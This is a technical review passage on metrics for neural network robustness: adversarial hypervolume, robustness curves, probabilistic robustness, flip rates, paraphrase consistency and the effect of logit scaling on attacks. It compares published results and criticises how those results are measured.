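Both models keep the right label at size 3 and lose it at size 4, so their robustness curves for the picture are identical at these sizes. The trapezoid rule estimates the area by averaging each pair of neighbouring margins, multiplying by the step length and adding the results. For F this gives 0.85 + 0.70 + 0.40 + 0.10 = 2.05, and for G it gives 0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 1.15. G loses more than half its margin in the first step, while F loses most of its after size 2.

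Guo and colleagues use a more cautious sum, which multiplies each step by the margin at its far end. This gives 1.6 for F and 0.7 for G. The sum can't exceed the true area because the lowest margin never rises as the perturbation grows. They also rescale the perturbation range to run from 0 to 1, which turns the area into an average margin of 0.40 for F and 0.175 for G. The error shrinks in proportion to the number of steps, and they found it negligible beyond ten. They used ten steps in their experiments and ran a 20-iteration gradient attack at each size.

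### Networks with nearly equal accuracy

In CIFAR-10 results from Guo and colleagues, the hypervolume separates networks that robust accuracy does not. The results use ε = 8/255 for the maximum norm and 0.5 for the Euclidean norm. All but one of the networks come from RobustBench.

| Norm | Network | Robust accuracy | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Rade, ResNet-18 | 57.71% | 0.364 |
| Maximum | Sehwag, ResNet-18 | 57.13% | 0.429 |
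| Maximum | Rebuffi, WideResNet-28-10 | 62.37% | 0.394 |
| Maximum | Sehwag, WideResNet-34-10 | 61.77% | 0.499 |
| Euclidean | Rade, ResNet-18 | 76.34% | 0.589 |
| Euclidean | Guo, ResNet-18 | 76.28% | 0.725 |

The Guo network was trained with TRADES, with ε increasing with each pass through the data. Over ten runs with different random seeds, its average robust accuracy was 76.35%, against 76.34% for the Rade network, but its hypervolume was 0.722 against 0.589, a difference too large to be due to chance.

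The gap is harder to interpret. Robust networks differ in their confidence on unaltered pictures, and a curve that starts higher encloses more area even if it falls just as fast. In another test, Guo and colleagues left out the synthetic training pictures their method normally uses. Robust accuracy under the maximum norm fell from 54.70% to 40.84%, but the hypervolume rose from 0.462 to 0.563. They suspect that the network had become overconfident and conclude that evaluators need both measures.

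Temperature can also change the hypervolume without changing any predicted labels, so the hypervolume alone can't show which network is more robust. Reporting the average margin at each perturbation size would show readers whether two curves start at different margins or fall differently.

### Weak defences and adaptive attacks

Guo and colleagues also claim that the hypervolume can measure the small gains from weak defences, whose robust accuracy is too low for a useful comparison. They tested three defences that alter the picture before an ordinary network processes it. JPEG compression discards fine detail, feature squeezing reduces the number of colour levels, and spatial smoothing blends neighbouring pixels.

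| Defence | Robust accuracy, Euclidean | Hypervolume, Euclidean | Robust accuracy, maximum | Hypervolume, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35% | 0.169 | 0.00% | 0.061 |
| JPEG compression | 7.61% | 0.052 | 3.19% | 0.0001 |
| Feature squeezing | 3.28% | 0.042 | 1.61% | 0.039 |
| Spatial smoothing | 20.21% | 0.203 | 5.91% | 0.011 |

The results don't support the claim well. Every defence has a higher robust accuracy than no defence, but in five of six cases its hypervolume is lower. The hypervolume of 0.0001 for JPEG compression is also hard to believe. If 3.19% of the pictures keep their label all the way to 8/255, their lowest margins would average only about 0.003.

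A more basic objection is that defences of this kind tend to fail against adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this by citing Athalye, Carlini and Wagner. JPEG compression and feature squeezing both round numbers, so a standard gradient attack may fail where one that replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation succeeds. Any gain measured with a standard attack may therefore reflect the attack's failure to find adversarial examples that exist, and averaging over ten perturbation sizes does not correct for this.

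### Curves for random noise

In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) draw curves for noise instead of attacks. They add Gaussian noise to each numeric feature, scaled to that feature's normal spread, and find a bound that the error stays below in 95% of the noise draws. The curve shows this bound as a multiple of the clean error. For classifiers, the error is a Brier score, which compares the output probabilities with an ideal answer of 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. The curve therefore reflects changes in the output probabilities, whereas probabilistic robustness concerns only the label.

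They then fit an S-shaped function, the Gompertz curve, to each result, rescale every fitted curve to run between 0 and 1, and compare the curves in pairs. A curve's index is the average share of the noise range over which it lies below the others. The table omits one of their five data sets, cancer deaths, because the network for it predicts a number and its clean error is therefore on a different scale.

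| Data set | Clean error | Noise level at which the bound doubles | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths | 10.19 | 0.05 | 0.987 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 0.020 | 0.30 | 0.404 |
| Heart disease | 0.106 | not reached at 1.0 | 0.276 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.014 | 0.15 | 0.171 |

The index ranks cancer deaths as the most robust, although its error doubles at the lowest noise level of all. It ranks heart disease below breast cancer, although the error for heart disease hasn't doubled even at the highest level. This happens because the rescaling removes each curve's height and keeps only its shape. The fitted cancer-deaths curve rises towards 242 times the clean error, but much of that rise comes at higher noise levels.

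Dividing by the clean error causes a milder distortion. If the clean error on handwritten digits doubled, it would still be about a quarter of the clean error on heart disease. The unscaled curves are more informative than the index. The index also ranks data sets, each with its own network, rather than competing models for one task.

### When a weak attack raises the curve

Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, used the area under the accuracy curve to evaluate classifiers that detect phishing links and network intrusions from tables of features. Their Robustness Index is the average accuracy under attack as ε goes from 0 to 0.30 of a feature's standard deviation. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026) reports the same kind of area under another name, for perturbations from 0.05 to 0.35, and notes that the metric is not new.

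For phishing links, the index depended heavily on the attack. Random forests and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, had almost equal clean accuracies of 0.977 and 0.981.

| Attack | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 0.915 | 0.980 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.805 | 0.653 |
| Square Attack | 0.793 | 0.362 |

ZOO estimates a gradient by changing one feature slightly and checking whether the output changes. XGBoost's output is constant within each small region of the input space, so the estimate is usually zero and the attack has no direction to follow. An evaluator who used only ZOO would have ranked XGBoost first with a nearly perfect score. Giving ZOO ten times as many steps made no difference.

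A fixed step size can also distort the curve. In the same study, ten-step PGD with steps of 0.01 looked weaker than the one-step FGSM attack on a neural network. A simpler explanation than the repeated projections that Rajhans and Khawarey blame is that ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.1, so the attack cannot use the larger changes allowed at perturbation sizes between 0.1 and 0.30. On the intrusion data, increasing the step to 0.05 lowered the index from 0.761 to 0.679, below FGSM's 0.713. Rajhans and Khawarey recommend scaling the step with ε.

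Even a well-designed attack can stop too early. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, kept ε fixed and varied the number of attack steps on 42 pretrained image networks. For a ViT-B/16, the share of correctly labelled pictures that survived the attack fell from 60.1% after ten steps to 8.4% after 200. For a DINO ViT-S/16, it fell by only 2.0 points. Longer attacks take more computing time, 41 GPU-hours for the full set instead of two.

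They found a warning sign, which they call drift, in the ten-step results. Suppose the gradient at the unaltered picture predicts that the margin can fall by 2.0. One large step lowers it by 1.5, and ten small steps lower it by 2.4. The drift is (2.4 − 1.5) / 2.0 = 0.45. A high value means that the small steps lowered the margin much more than the large step did, so further steps may well lower it more. Across the 42 networks, median drift had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the later loss, while the ten-step survival rate had a correlation of almost zero. The 11 networks with the highest drift all lost at least 20 points, as did 6 others.

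A similar weakness probably affects the ImageNet part of the hypervolume study. Guo and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 49.55% at a perturbation size of 4/255 for a network by Wong and colleagues. Scionis and colleagues measured 27.2% at the same size for what appears to be the same network. A search this weak would overestimate the margins, and therefore the hypervolume.

An evaluator can still save effort when comparing curves, because a stronger attack can only lower robust accuracy. Scionis and colleagues suggest first testing a new defence with a set of attacks that needs little compute. If its curve already lies below the fully tested curve of an older defence, the evaluator can stop. This comparison is sound for the attacks they use, but a new attack could still lower the older curve. All their attacks rely on gradients, so they do not give faithful results for defences with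 non-differentiable parts.

### What one area hides

Two different networks can have the same area. Suppose one fails on every picture at 4/255, while another mislabels half the pictures before any perturbation and fails on the rest at 8/255. The average distance is 4/255 for both, but at 3/255 the first network still labels every picture correctly and the second only half of them. The hypervolume includes a third quantity, so a high value can come from many pictures with modest margins or from a few with very large ones.

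Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) showed in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that such an average can be badly misleading. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of a picture and answers with the most common label. The larger that label's share of the copies, the larger the radius within which the answer provably cannot change. The average certified radius is the mean of this radius over all pictures, with wrong answers counting as zero.

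They compared two classifiers on a data set with two equally common classes. One always gives the same answer, so it is wrong on half the inputs. The other is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every input. With 100 copies per input, the second classifier has the higher average radius, 0.756 against 0.750. With 200 copies, the constant classifier has the higher average, 0.913 against 0.909, and it stays ahead as the number of copies grows. The radius rises very steeply as the share of copies classified correctly approaches 100%, so perfect stability on easy inputs outweighs failure on hard ones.

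Researchers had been optimising for this average. Sun and colleagues found ten papers on training for randomised smoothing that adapted the underlying network and claimed a new best result. Seven of them based the claim on the average radius, without improving results at every perturbation size. On CIFAR-10, the leading methods produced networks that did worse on hard pictures than networks simply trained with noise. Sun and colleagues set a new record for average radius by discarding hard pictures during training and concentrating on easy ones. They recommend publishing the whole distribution of radii across inputs instead of the average.

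### Choosing the largest ε

The area under a robust accuracy curve avoids comparing models at a single ε, but it requires choosing the largest ε to include, and that choice can change the ranking. Linear interpolation between the CIFAR-10 values that Risse and colleagues measured gives an average robust accuracy of 57% for adversarial training and 55% for KW between ε = 1/255 and 2/255. Between 1/255 and 8/255, the averages are 32% for adversarial training and 41% for KW.

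The studies set the upper limit on perturbation size in different ways. Guo and colleagues stop at the usual benchmark sizes, which keeps the hypervolume comparable with robust accuracy but leaves out larger perturbations. Rajhans and Khawarey stop at 0.30 because accuracy under their strongest attack had mostly levelled off by then, and they warn that values are comparable only when the limit is the same. In network traffic, some perturbations within that limit are impossible because the number of packets restricts the number of bytes. Scionis and colleagues continue until even the best defence fails on every image. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off but counts stability at sizes where the true label may no longer apply.

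Risse and colleagues argue that the limit should depend on the data. They found that, in the maximum norm, the smallest distance between pictures from different classes was 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for traffic signs. Once ε reaches half that distance, both pictures can be changed into the same image, and no classifier can give that image both correct labels. An ε of 0.3 is therefore possible for MNIST but far too large for the traffic signs, where conflicts begin at 0.035, or about 9/255.

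For CIFAR-10 the same calculation gives 0.135, or about 34/255. That is too high for a practical limit. Bartoldson and colleagues found that some attacked pictures no longer fit their labels even at 8/255. The distance between classes can therefore rule out an ε as too large, but a smaller ε may still make some pictures unrecognisable.

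## Stability under random perturbations

Robustness curves and hypervolumes still describe the worst perturbation at each size. But many perturbations don't come from an attacker, such as noise from a camera sensor or compression of a photograph by a website. For these, it is useful to measure how often the network mislabels the input. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, give the example of a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car. Such a network almost certainly can't be made perfectly robust, so its manufacturer needs to know whether failures are rare enough to accept.

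### From one picture to a test set

For a picture x with true label y, probabilistic robustness (PR) is

PR(x) = probability that the predicted label of x + δ equals y, for δ drawn from a chosen noise distribution

*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2024) compares two points that each have an adversarial example nearby. The classifier is right on 99% of the region around one point and only 1% of the region around the other, so under uniform noise over the region, their PR values are 0.99 and 0.01.

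There are two common ways to summarise a data set. One is the average of PR(x) over the pictures. The other is quantile accuracy, which Robey and colleagues proposed in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022):

ProbAcc(ρ) = share of pictures with PR(x) ≥ 1 − ρ

Here ρ is the failure rate that the evaluator is willing to accept on a single picture. The two summaries can disagree, as these models with four pictures each show:

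| Model | PR of the four pictures | Average PR | ProbAcc(0.05) | ProbAcc(0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.97, 0.97, 0.97, 0.97 | 0.97 | 1 | 0 |
| J | 1, 1, 1, 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

### How many draws a rare failure needs

The simplest way to estimate PR is Monte Carlo sampling, which draws N random perturbations, runs the network on each perturbed copy of the input and takes the share classified correctly. The standard error is √(PR × (1 − PR)/N), so 100 draws at a PR of 0.9 give a standard error of about 0.03.

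Drawing 100 random perturbations per picture is enough to estimate an average over thousands of pictures, but not to apply a strict threshold to each one. A picture with a true failure rate of 2% has a 40% chance of failing at most once in 100 draws and so wrongly passing the test for ρ = 0.01.

Rare failures take far more draws to detect and measure. If a failure has probability p, the chance of not seeing it in N draws is (1 − p)^N. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure therefore takes about 3/p draws, and estimating p to within about 10% of its value takes about 100/p.

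| Failure probability | Draws for a 95% chance of one failure | Draws for a standard error of 10% of p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 100 million |

Han and colleagues needed about 10,000 random draws per picture before the estimate settled on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. For the whole CIFAR-10 test set, that means 100 million predictions. To avoid this sampling, they treat the borders between classes as flat near the picture. With two classes and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the probability of keeping the label is then Φ(distance to the border / σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a distance of 2σ, this gives 97.7%. The approximation becomes less accurate as the noise grows or the border curves. *PROVEN* (2018) instead turns existing worst-case proofs into guaranteed lower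 bounds on the probability, with very little extra computation.

### Breaking a rare event into common ones

Webb and colleagues estimate very small failure probabilities with adaptive multi-level splitting, a statistical method. The method uses a score s, which is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the originally predicted class. The predicted label changes when s reaches zero.

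1. Draw 10,000 noisy copies of the picture and calculate s for each.
2. Keep the tenth with the highest scores. The lowest score among them becomes the current level.
3. Duplicate the kept copies until there are 10,000 again, then move each one by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes s below the level.
4. Repeat until the level reaches zero, and multiply the shares kept at each stage.

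Suppose three rounds each keep 10% of the copies, and 40% of the copies in the last round have a score of zero or more. The failure probability is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.0004. Each round only has to estimate the probability of a common event. If failure were ten times rarer, this method would need one more round, whereas plain sampling would need ten times as many draws.

The splitting method was tested on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Verification tools had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network could be violated and that the other 328 could not. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws per property missed 8 of the 172. Splitting found violations of all 172, typically in 3 seconds per run, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. Neither method reported a violation of the other 328.

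The method can prove that a violation exists by finding one, but finding none is only statistical evidence that none exists. If no violation is possible, the rounds would never end, so the evaluator sets a probability below which the method stops and reports zero. Webb and colleagues accept that the method is therefore a poor choice against a capable attacker, who may find the violations it misses.

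The method is also slow on larger networks. On a CIFAR-100 network with about two million parameters, one estimate for one picture took 5 to 15 minutes. At that rate, 10,000 test pictures would take about 35 to 104 days.

### What training does to noise and attack results

*PRBENCH* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one behind TRADES) compares training methods on both kinds of robustness. It covers 229 models across 7 datasets and 10 network designs. The table gives some of the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in percent. The noise is uniform and changes each colour value by at most the stated radius. A radius of 0.03 is close to the usual 8/255, and 0.12 is about four times as large.

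| Training | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Average PR at 0.03 | Average PR at 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 0.0 | 97.64 | 47.07 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17 | 0.0 | 99.12 | 70.48 |
| CVaR | 89.91 | 0.0 | 98.67 | 68.27 |
| PGD | 83.83 | 46.34 | 99.63 | 94.85 |
| CLP | 81.47 | 49.05 | 99.53 | 94.54 |
| KL-PGD | 87.55 | 44.77 | 99.63 | 94.72 |

Uniform-noise training adds one random perturbation to each training picture. Robey and colleagues' method, CVaR (conditional value at risk), trains on the noisy copies with the highest losses. The last three methods are forms of adversarial training. CLP penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked pictures, and KL-PGD creates its attacks by maximising KL divergence.

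The first three networks all fail equally under AutoAttack, but their PR at a radius of 0.12 differs by up to 23 points. The adversarially trained networks differ mostly in their accuracy under AutoAttack. CLP beats KL-PGD by more than four points on that measure, while their PR is almost the same. The CVaR network still scored 33.45% under 20 steps of PGD, which shows that a weak attack can overstate robustness.

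Random noise rarely changes the label of a picture, even when an attack can. KL-PGD labels 87.55% of the pictures correctly, and about half of those survive AutoAttack. If the attack used about the same radius as the noise, the pictures that survive have a PR of 1 at 0.03, and the rest must keep their labels in about 99.2% of the noise draws for the average PR to reach 99.63%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves both adversarial robustness and probabilistic robustness (PR), generally without separate training for PR. Training on noise improves PR but leaves accuracy under strong attacks near zero. They cautiously suggest there may be little practical need for methods that target only PR.

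How much of a trade-off the improvement involves depends on which pictures are counted. Their PR figures average only over pictures the network classifies correctly without noise, because they don't consider holding on to a wrong answer meaningful robustness. After examining the code from *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, they concluded that its ProbAcc seemed to include pictures the network misclassified without noise.

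The correction separates stability from accuracy, but it also tests each network on a different set of pictures and hides the clean accuracy that adversarial training gives up. Multiplying PR by clean accuracy gives the approximate share of all test pictures that a network labels correctly under noise. (The true share is slightly higher, because noise occasionally corrects a mistake.)

| Training | Radius 0.03 | Radius 0.08 | Radius 0.12 |
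|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6 | 72.3 | 44.6 |
| Uniform noise | 93.3 | 85.6 | 66.4 |
| KL-PGD | 87.2 | 85.7 | 82.9 |

For small noise, the network trained on noise is the best of the three and KL-PGD is the worst, despite having the highest PR. At a noise level of 0.12, KL-PGD is the best and the ordinary network is the worst. The noise-trained network is a better choice than KL-PGD for someone who expects only slight sensor noise and no attacker, and it takes about a ninth as long to train.

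Zhang and colleagues also report that noise training generalises better than PGD training. At a radius of 0.03, the gap in PR between training and test pictures was 4.83 points for uniform noise and 11.4 for PGD. The PGD gap can't have been measured only on correctly labelled pictures, because adding it to PGD's test figure of 99.63 would put the training figure above 100. It probably includes the gap in clean accuracy, so it isn't good evidence about stability alone.

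Later work makes the case against specialised training less clear. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *PROBABILISTIC ADVERSARIAL TRAINING*, generate attacked pictures with a partly random search and give those with the highest losses slightly less weight. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, their network had a higher PR than one trained with PGD (80.62% compared with 77.03% at a noise scale of 0.2), but lower accuracy under a PGD attack (32.53% compared with 45.80%). The two networks had almost equal clean accuracy.

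### Why noise misses what an attack finds

A network that withstands large random changes to a picture can still misclassify it after a tiny chosen one. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) explains this through the number of dimensions. To change the label, a perturbation has to move the picture across the border between two classes. An attack goes straight towards that border. Random noise is spread over all 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture, so typically only about 1/55 of its length (one over the square root of 3,072) lies along the line to the border, and half the time that part points away from it.

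They make this precise for a flat border at a distance ε from the picture, measured in the Euclidean norm. If the noise comes from a ball of radius r around the picture in n dimensions, then

probability of crossing the border ≤ ½ × (1 − ε²/r²)^(n/2)

The term in brackets is less than one, so the limit shrinks exponentially as n grows. To compare this with real networks, Sutton and colleagues trained a separate small network for each pair of classes. About 90% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures had an adversarial example. They drew 2,000 random perturbations around each of those pictures and checked whether any changed the label.

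| Noise radius, relative to the smallest attack found | Limit for one draw, flat border | Pictures with at least one failure in 2,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 × 10^−193 | 0.17% |
| 5 times | 3 × 10^−28 | 2.57% |
| 10 times | 1 × 10^−7 | 40.57% |

The measurements support the main claim, since noise twice as long as a successful attack almost never changes the model's prediction. But noise changes the prediction far more often than it would if the border were flat. Curved borders could explain this, and so could an attack that misses the nearest border. If the true distance to the border were half of what the attack found, noise 10 times as long as the attack would change the prediction in about 0.3% of draws, and this would almost certainly happen at least once in 2,000 draws.

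ImageNet pictures have about 150,000 dimensions, so random noise should be even less effective on them. In a pretrained ResNet50, 94.2% of the pictures had an adversarial example, but noise 10 times as long as the adversarial perturbation changed the label of only 2.5%.

The argument assumes that pictures lie some distance from the border. Sutton and colleagues also constructed a case in which the typical distance shrinks to zero as the number of dimensions grows, and the chance that random noise causes an error stays fixed. Even a small margin is therefore enough for random tests to miss a weakness that an attack can exploit. In their experiments, adding even large noise during training barely reduced the number of vulnerable pictures and lowered accuracy a lot.

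### What the noise distribution assumes

A PR figure should be reported with its noise distribution, just as robust accuracy should be reported with a norm and ε. For the ordinary ResNet-18 in PRBench, PR at a radius of 0.12 was 47.07% under uniform noise, 30.6% under Gaussian noise and 29.79% under Laplace noise, which has more extreme values. With PGD training, the figures were 94.85%, 91.54% and 91.29%.

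The differences probably have more to do with the amount of noise than with the shape of its distribution. Han and colleagues show that, in high dimensions, most kinds of noise that perturb each value independently affect a nearly flat decision boundary in the same way as Gaussian noise. The effect then depends on the standard deviation, which is only 0.07 for uniform noise with a radius of 0.12. To compare distributions, evaluators should therefore match their standard deviations.

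The stronger assumption is that the noise affects each pixel independently. Fog, blur and brightness changes alter many pixels together, so their effects don't average out as independent pixel noise does. A high PR under uniform noise is therefore weak evidence that a model is stable under any of these changes.

Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, argue that evaluators should model the likely errors for each application, and even for each input. They also show that the distance to the nearest adversarial example is not a valid substitute for modeling these errors. Suppose a classifier uses two sensors, with typical errors of 0.1 and 2 units. One input is 1 unit from the decision border along the precise sensor's axis, and another is 2 units away along the imprecise sensor's axis. The first input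 is closer to the border, but its label would change only if the error were ten times its usual size. The second input's label has about a 16% chance of changing.

They recommend plain sampling only for inputs with few dimensions. Han and colleagues point out that the sampling error doesn't grow with the number of dimensions. The harder problem with photographs is describing realistic errors in thousands of related values. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate for when the distribution is unknown. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, Zhao (2025) discusses the difficulty of turning a failure probability for one model into a safety claim about the whole system.

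### Flips along a sequence of frames

ImageNet-P replaces abstract noise with short image sequences. Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). It has ten types of perturbation, and in most of them the picture changes slightly from one frame to the next. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) writes the basic measure, for m sequences of n frames, as

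flip probability = (number of frames whose label differs from that of the frame before) / (m × (n − 1))

If a network labels six frames cat, cat, dog, dog, cat, cat, its label changes twice in five steps, so its flip probability is 0.4. If the labels are cat, cat, cat, dog, dog, dog, the flip probability is only 0.2, even though more frames are wrong if the picture shows a cat. Like the robust ratio, flip probability doesn't depend on the true label, so it should be reported with clean accuracy.

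Some perturbations cause more flips than others, so the benchmark divides a network's flip probability on each perturbation by that of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, and averages the results to get the mean flip rate. If AlexNet flips with probability 0.5 on a perturbation, the two networks above have flip rates of 0.8 and 0.4. Noise sequences need a slightly different calculation because their frames have no order in time, as *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) notes.

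Stability can be useful even without a true label. Scher and Trügler describe an insurer whose model rejects an applicant. If the applicant objects, the insurer can show that slightly different inputs would have led to the same decision, even if no one knows what the right decision was.

### Embeddings

Some image models have no labels to flip. A vision foundation model turns a picture into an embedding, a long list of numbers that other programs then use for tasks such as classification or estimating depth. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, measure how far the embedding moves when someone edits the picture. They scale every embedding to length 1 and compare three measures, each running from 0 (no movement) to 1:

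- cosine measure = (1 − lowest cosine similarity between any two edited versions) / 2
- Euclidean measure = (largest distance between any two edited versions) / 2
- DivergenceRadius = radius of the smallest ball that contains all the versions

If the embeddings of three edited versions point in directions 120 degrees apart, their lowest cosine similarity is −0.5, so the cosine measure is 0.75. The Euclidean measure is always the square root of the cosine measure, so it is 0.87. DivergenceRadius, the radius of the smallest ball around all three embeddings, is 1. Liu and colleagues prefer DivergenceRadius because they want evenly spread embeddings to get the worst possible score. However, such extreme spreading didn't occur in their tests, and the measures led to the same conclusions.

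These measures describe the largest movement over a range of edits, so they are closer to a worst case than to PR, but the range is realistic and no attacker searches it. Liu and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINO v2 families on nine edits, including JPEG compression, brightness and blur, each at five evenly spaced settings. They judged the models generally not robust, though transformers were more stable than convolutional networks of similar size. The average accuracy of classifiers built on the embeddings varied roughly linearly with the measures, so an evaluator can use a simple regression to predict how much accuracy the edits will remove.

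### Reworded questions

For language models, a natural perturbation is a different wording of the same question. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. A language model reworded the questions, and automatic checks removed any rewordings that changed the meaning. The models answered without random sampling, so only the wording could change the result.

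Their average accuracy over all wordings closely resembles average PR, and their strict accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly in every wording, closely resembles ProbAcc with ρ = 0. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the grade for the original wording differs from the most common grade over all wordings. The last column of the table gives the share of questions that received at least two different grades. All figures are percentages.

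| Model and test | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, majority grade | Mismatch rate | Mixed grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA (facts) | 38.3 | 38.4 | 13.9 | 29.7 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, TruthfulQA (facts) | 16.9 | 16.9 | 23.1 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K (mathematics) | 94.0 | 93.6 | 3.1 | 15.1 |

Accuracy hardly changes because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. The factual tests also have a third grade, "not attempted", so a model that declines to answer one wording and gets another wrong counts as a mismatch. Qwen-3 0.6B had a mismatch rate of 9.1% on SimpleQA even though its accuracy was 0.0% in every version. Some rewordings may also have changed the question, since human checkers agreed that the paired questions asked the same thing in only 92–98% of cases. The models are no longer recent, and within the Qwen-3 family the larger ones were more consistent.

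Strict accuracy also depends on how many wordings the evaluator tries. A model that answers each wording correctly with 95% probability, independently of the others, gets all 5 wordings right 77% of the time but all 20 right only 36% of the time. Strict scores are therefore comparable only when the number of wordings is the same.

The same approach works for models that judge or interpret images. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that watch a robot and score its progress towards a goal. Its flip rate is the share of reworded goals that change the verdict given under the original wording. Its score crossing rate is the share of robot runs judged a failure under one wording and a success under another, so it doesn't treat any one wording as the standard. In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026), a medical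 model answered 78.7% of questions correctly about chest X-rays in the PadChest collection, but 74% of its predictions flipped under rewording. Additional training reduced that to 13%.

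## How the scale of confidence distorts stability measures

Flip rates and robustness curves depend only on predicted labels. The robust ratio, KL divergence and adversarial hypervolume use probabilities, which also depend on the overall size of the logits. Two networks can therefore give every image the same label and still score very differently on these three measures.

### The same labels at every scale

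Multiplying all of a network's logits by a positive constant s, which is the same as using a temperature of 1/s, doesn't change its predicted labels. Each picture therefore keeps the same adversarial examples, as *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) points out, and true robust accuracy stays the same at every ε.

The probabilities do change. With two classes, the probability of the predicted class depends on d, its logit minus the other logit:

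p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × d))

Suppose d is 2 on a clean picture. One attack lowers it to 1, and a stronger attack lowers it to −1, which changes the label.

| Scale s | p at d = 2 | p at d = 1 | Shift | p at d = −1 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.550 | 0.525 | 0.025 | 0.475 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.150 | 0.269 | 0.612 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.993 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, the fall from 2 to 1 counts as unstable at scale 1 but stable at the other two. An overconfident network looks stable because its probability stays close to 1 until the label is about to change, and an underconfident one because all its probabilities stay close to 0.5. At scale 0.1, the picture counts as stable even after the attack has changed its label.

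The effect is large enough to reverse the comparison between models A and B from the four-picture example. Both had a clean confidence of 0.95, which ruled out temperature as an explanation for their different robust ratios of 0.75 and 0 at b = 0.1. But someone could rescale B afterwards:

| B's logits multiplied by | Clean confidence | Robust accuracy | Robust ratio at b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
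| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 28 | above 0.999 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

B can equal A or beat it without a single label changing.

As s grows, the probability of the originally predicted class approaches 1 where that class still ranks first and 0 where it doesn't. Every shift is then close to 0 or 1, so any ordinary tolerance separates the two groups in the same way. The robust ratio becomes the share of pictures whose label the attack leaves unchanged, which adds almost no information to robust accuracy. It exceeds robust accuracy only by the share of pictures with a stable wrong label, which is at most the clean error rate. For a network with a clean accuracy of 85% and a robust accuracy of 60%, the ratio must lie between 60% and 75%.

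When a network is extremely confident, the margin of the true class stays close to 1 until the network misclassifies the input, so the hypervolume approaches the area under the robust accuracy curve. When confidence is very low, the hypervolume shrinks towards zero, which makes the network look very unstable, while the robust ratio rises to 1, which makes it look very stable.

Lyu and colleagues did not report the confidence or calibration of their three deepfake detectors. Some of the difference between the detectors' robust ratios could therefore come from the scale of their logits.

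### Attacks depend on the scale too

Robust accuracy measured with an attack can also change with the scale, even though the true value can't. PGD follows the gradient of the cross-entropy, which for two classes is

gradient of the loss = −s × (1 − p_y) × gradient of d

where d is now the logit of the true class minus the other one. At d = 2, the factor s × (1 − p_y) is 0.119 at scale 1, 0.0002 at scale 5 and about 10^−85 at scale 100. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small value does no harm in itself. But a standard 32-bit number can't hold a positive value below about 10^−45. The computer stores zero instead, and the attack has no direction to follow.

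Croce and Hein ran 100 steps of PGD on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. With the original logits, the gradient was zero for almost every colour value and the attack achieved little. Dividing the logits was enough to make the robustness estimate much more accurate. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) extended the range to factors from 0.001 to 1,000 and also found that rescaling clearly changed accuracy under PGD.

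Logits that are too small can weaken an attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) examined a published defence that gives training images different weights. Multiplying the defence's logits by 10 only during the attack noticeably lowered its robust accuracy. One likely reason is that with many classes and nearly equal probabilities, the cross-entropy gradient pushes towards all the wrong classes instead of the closest competitor.

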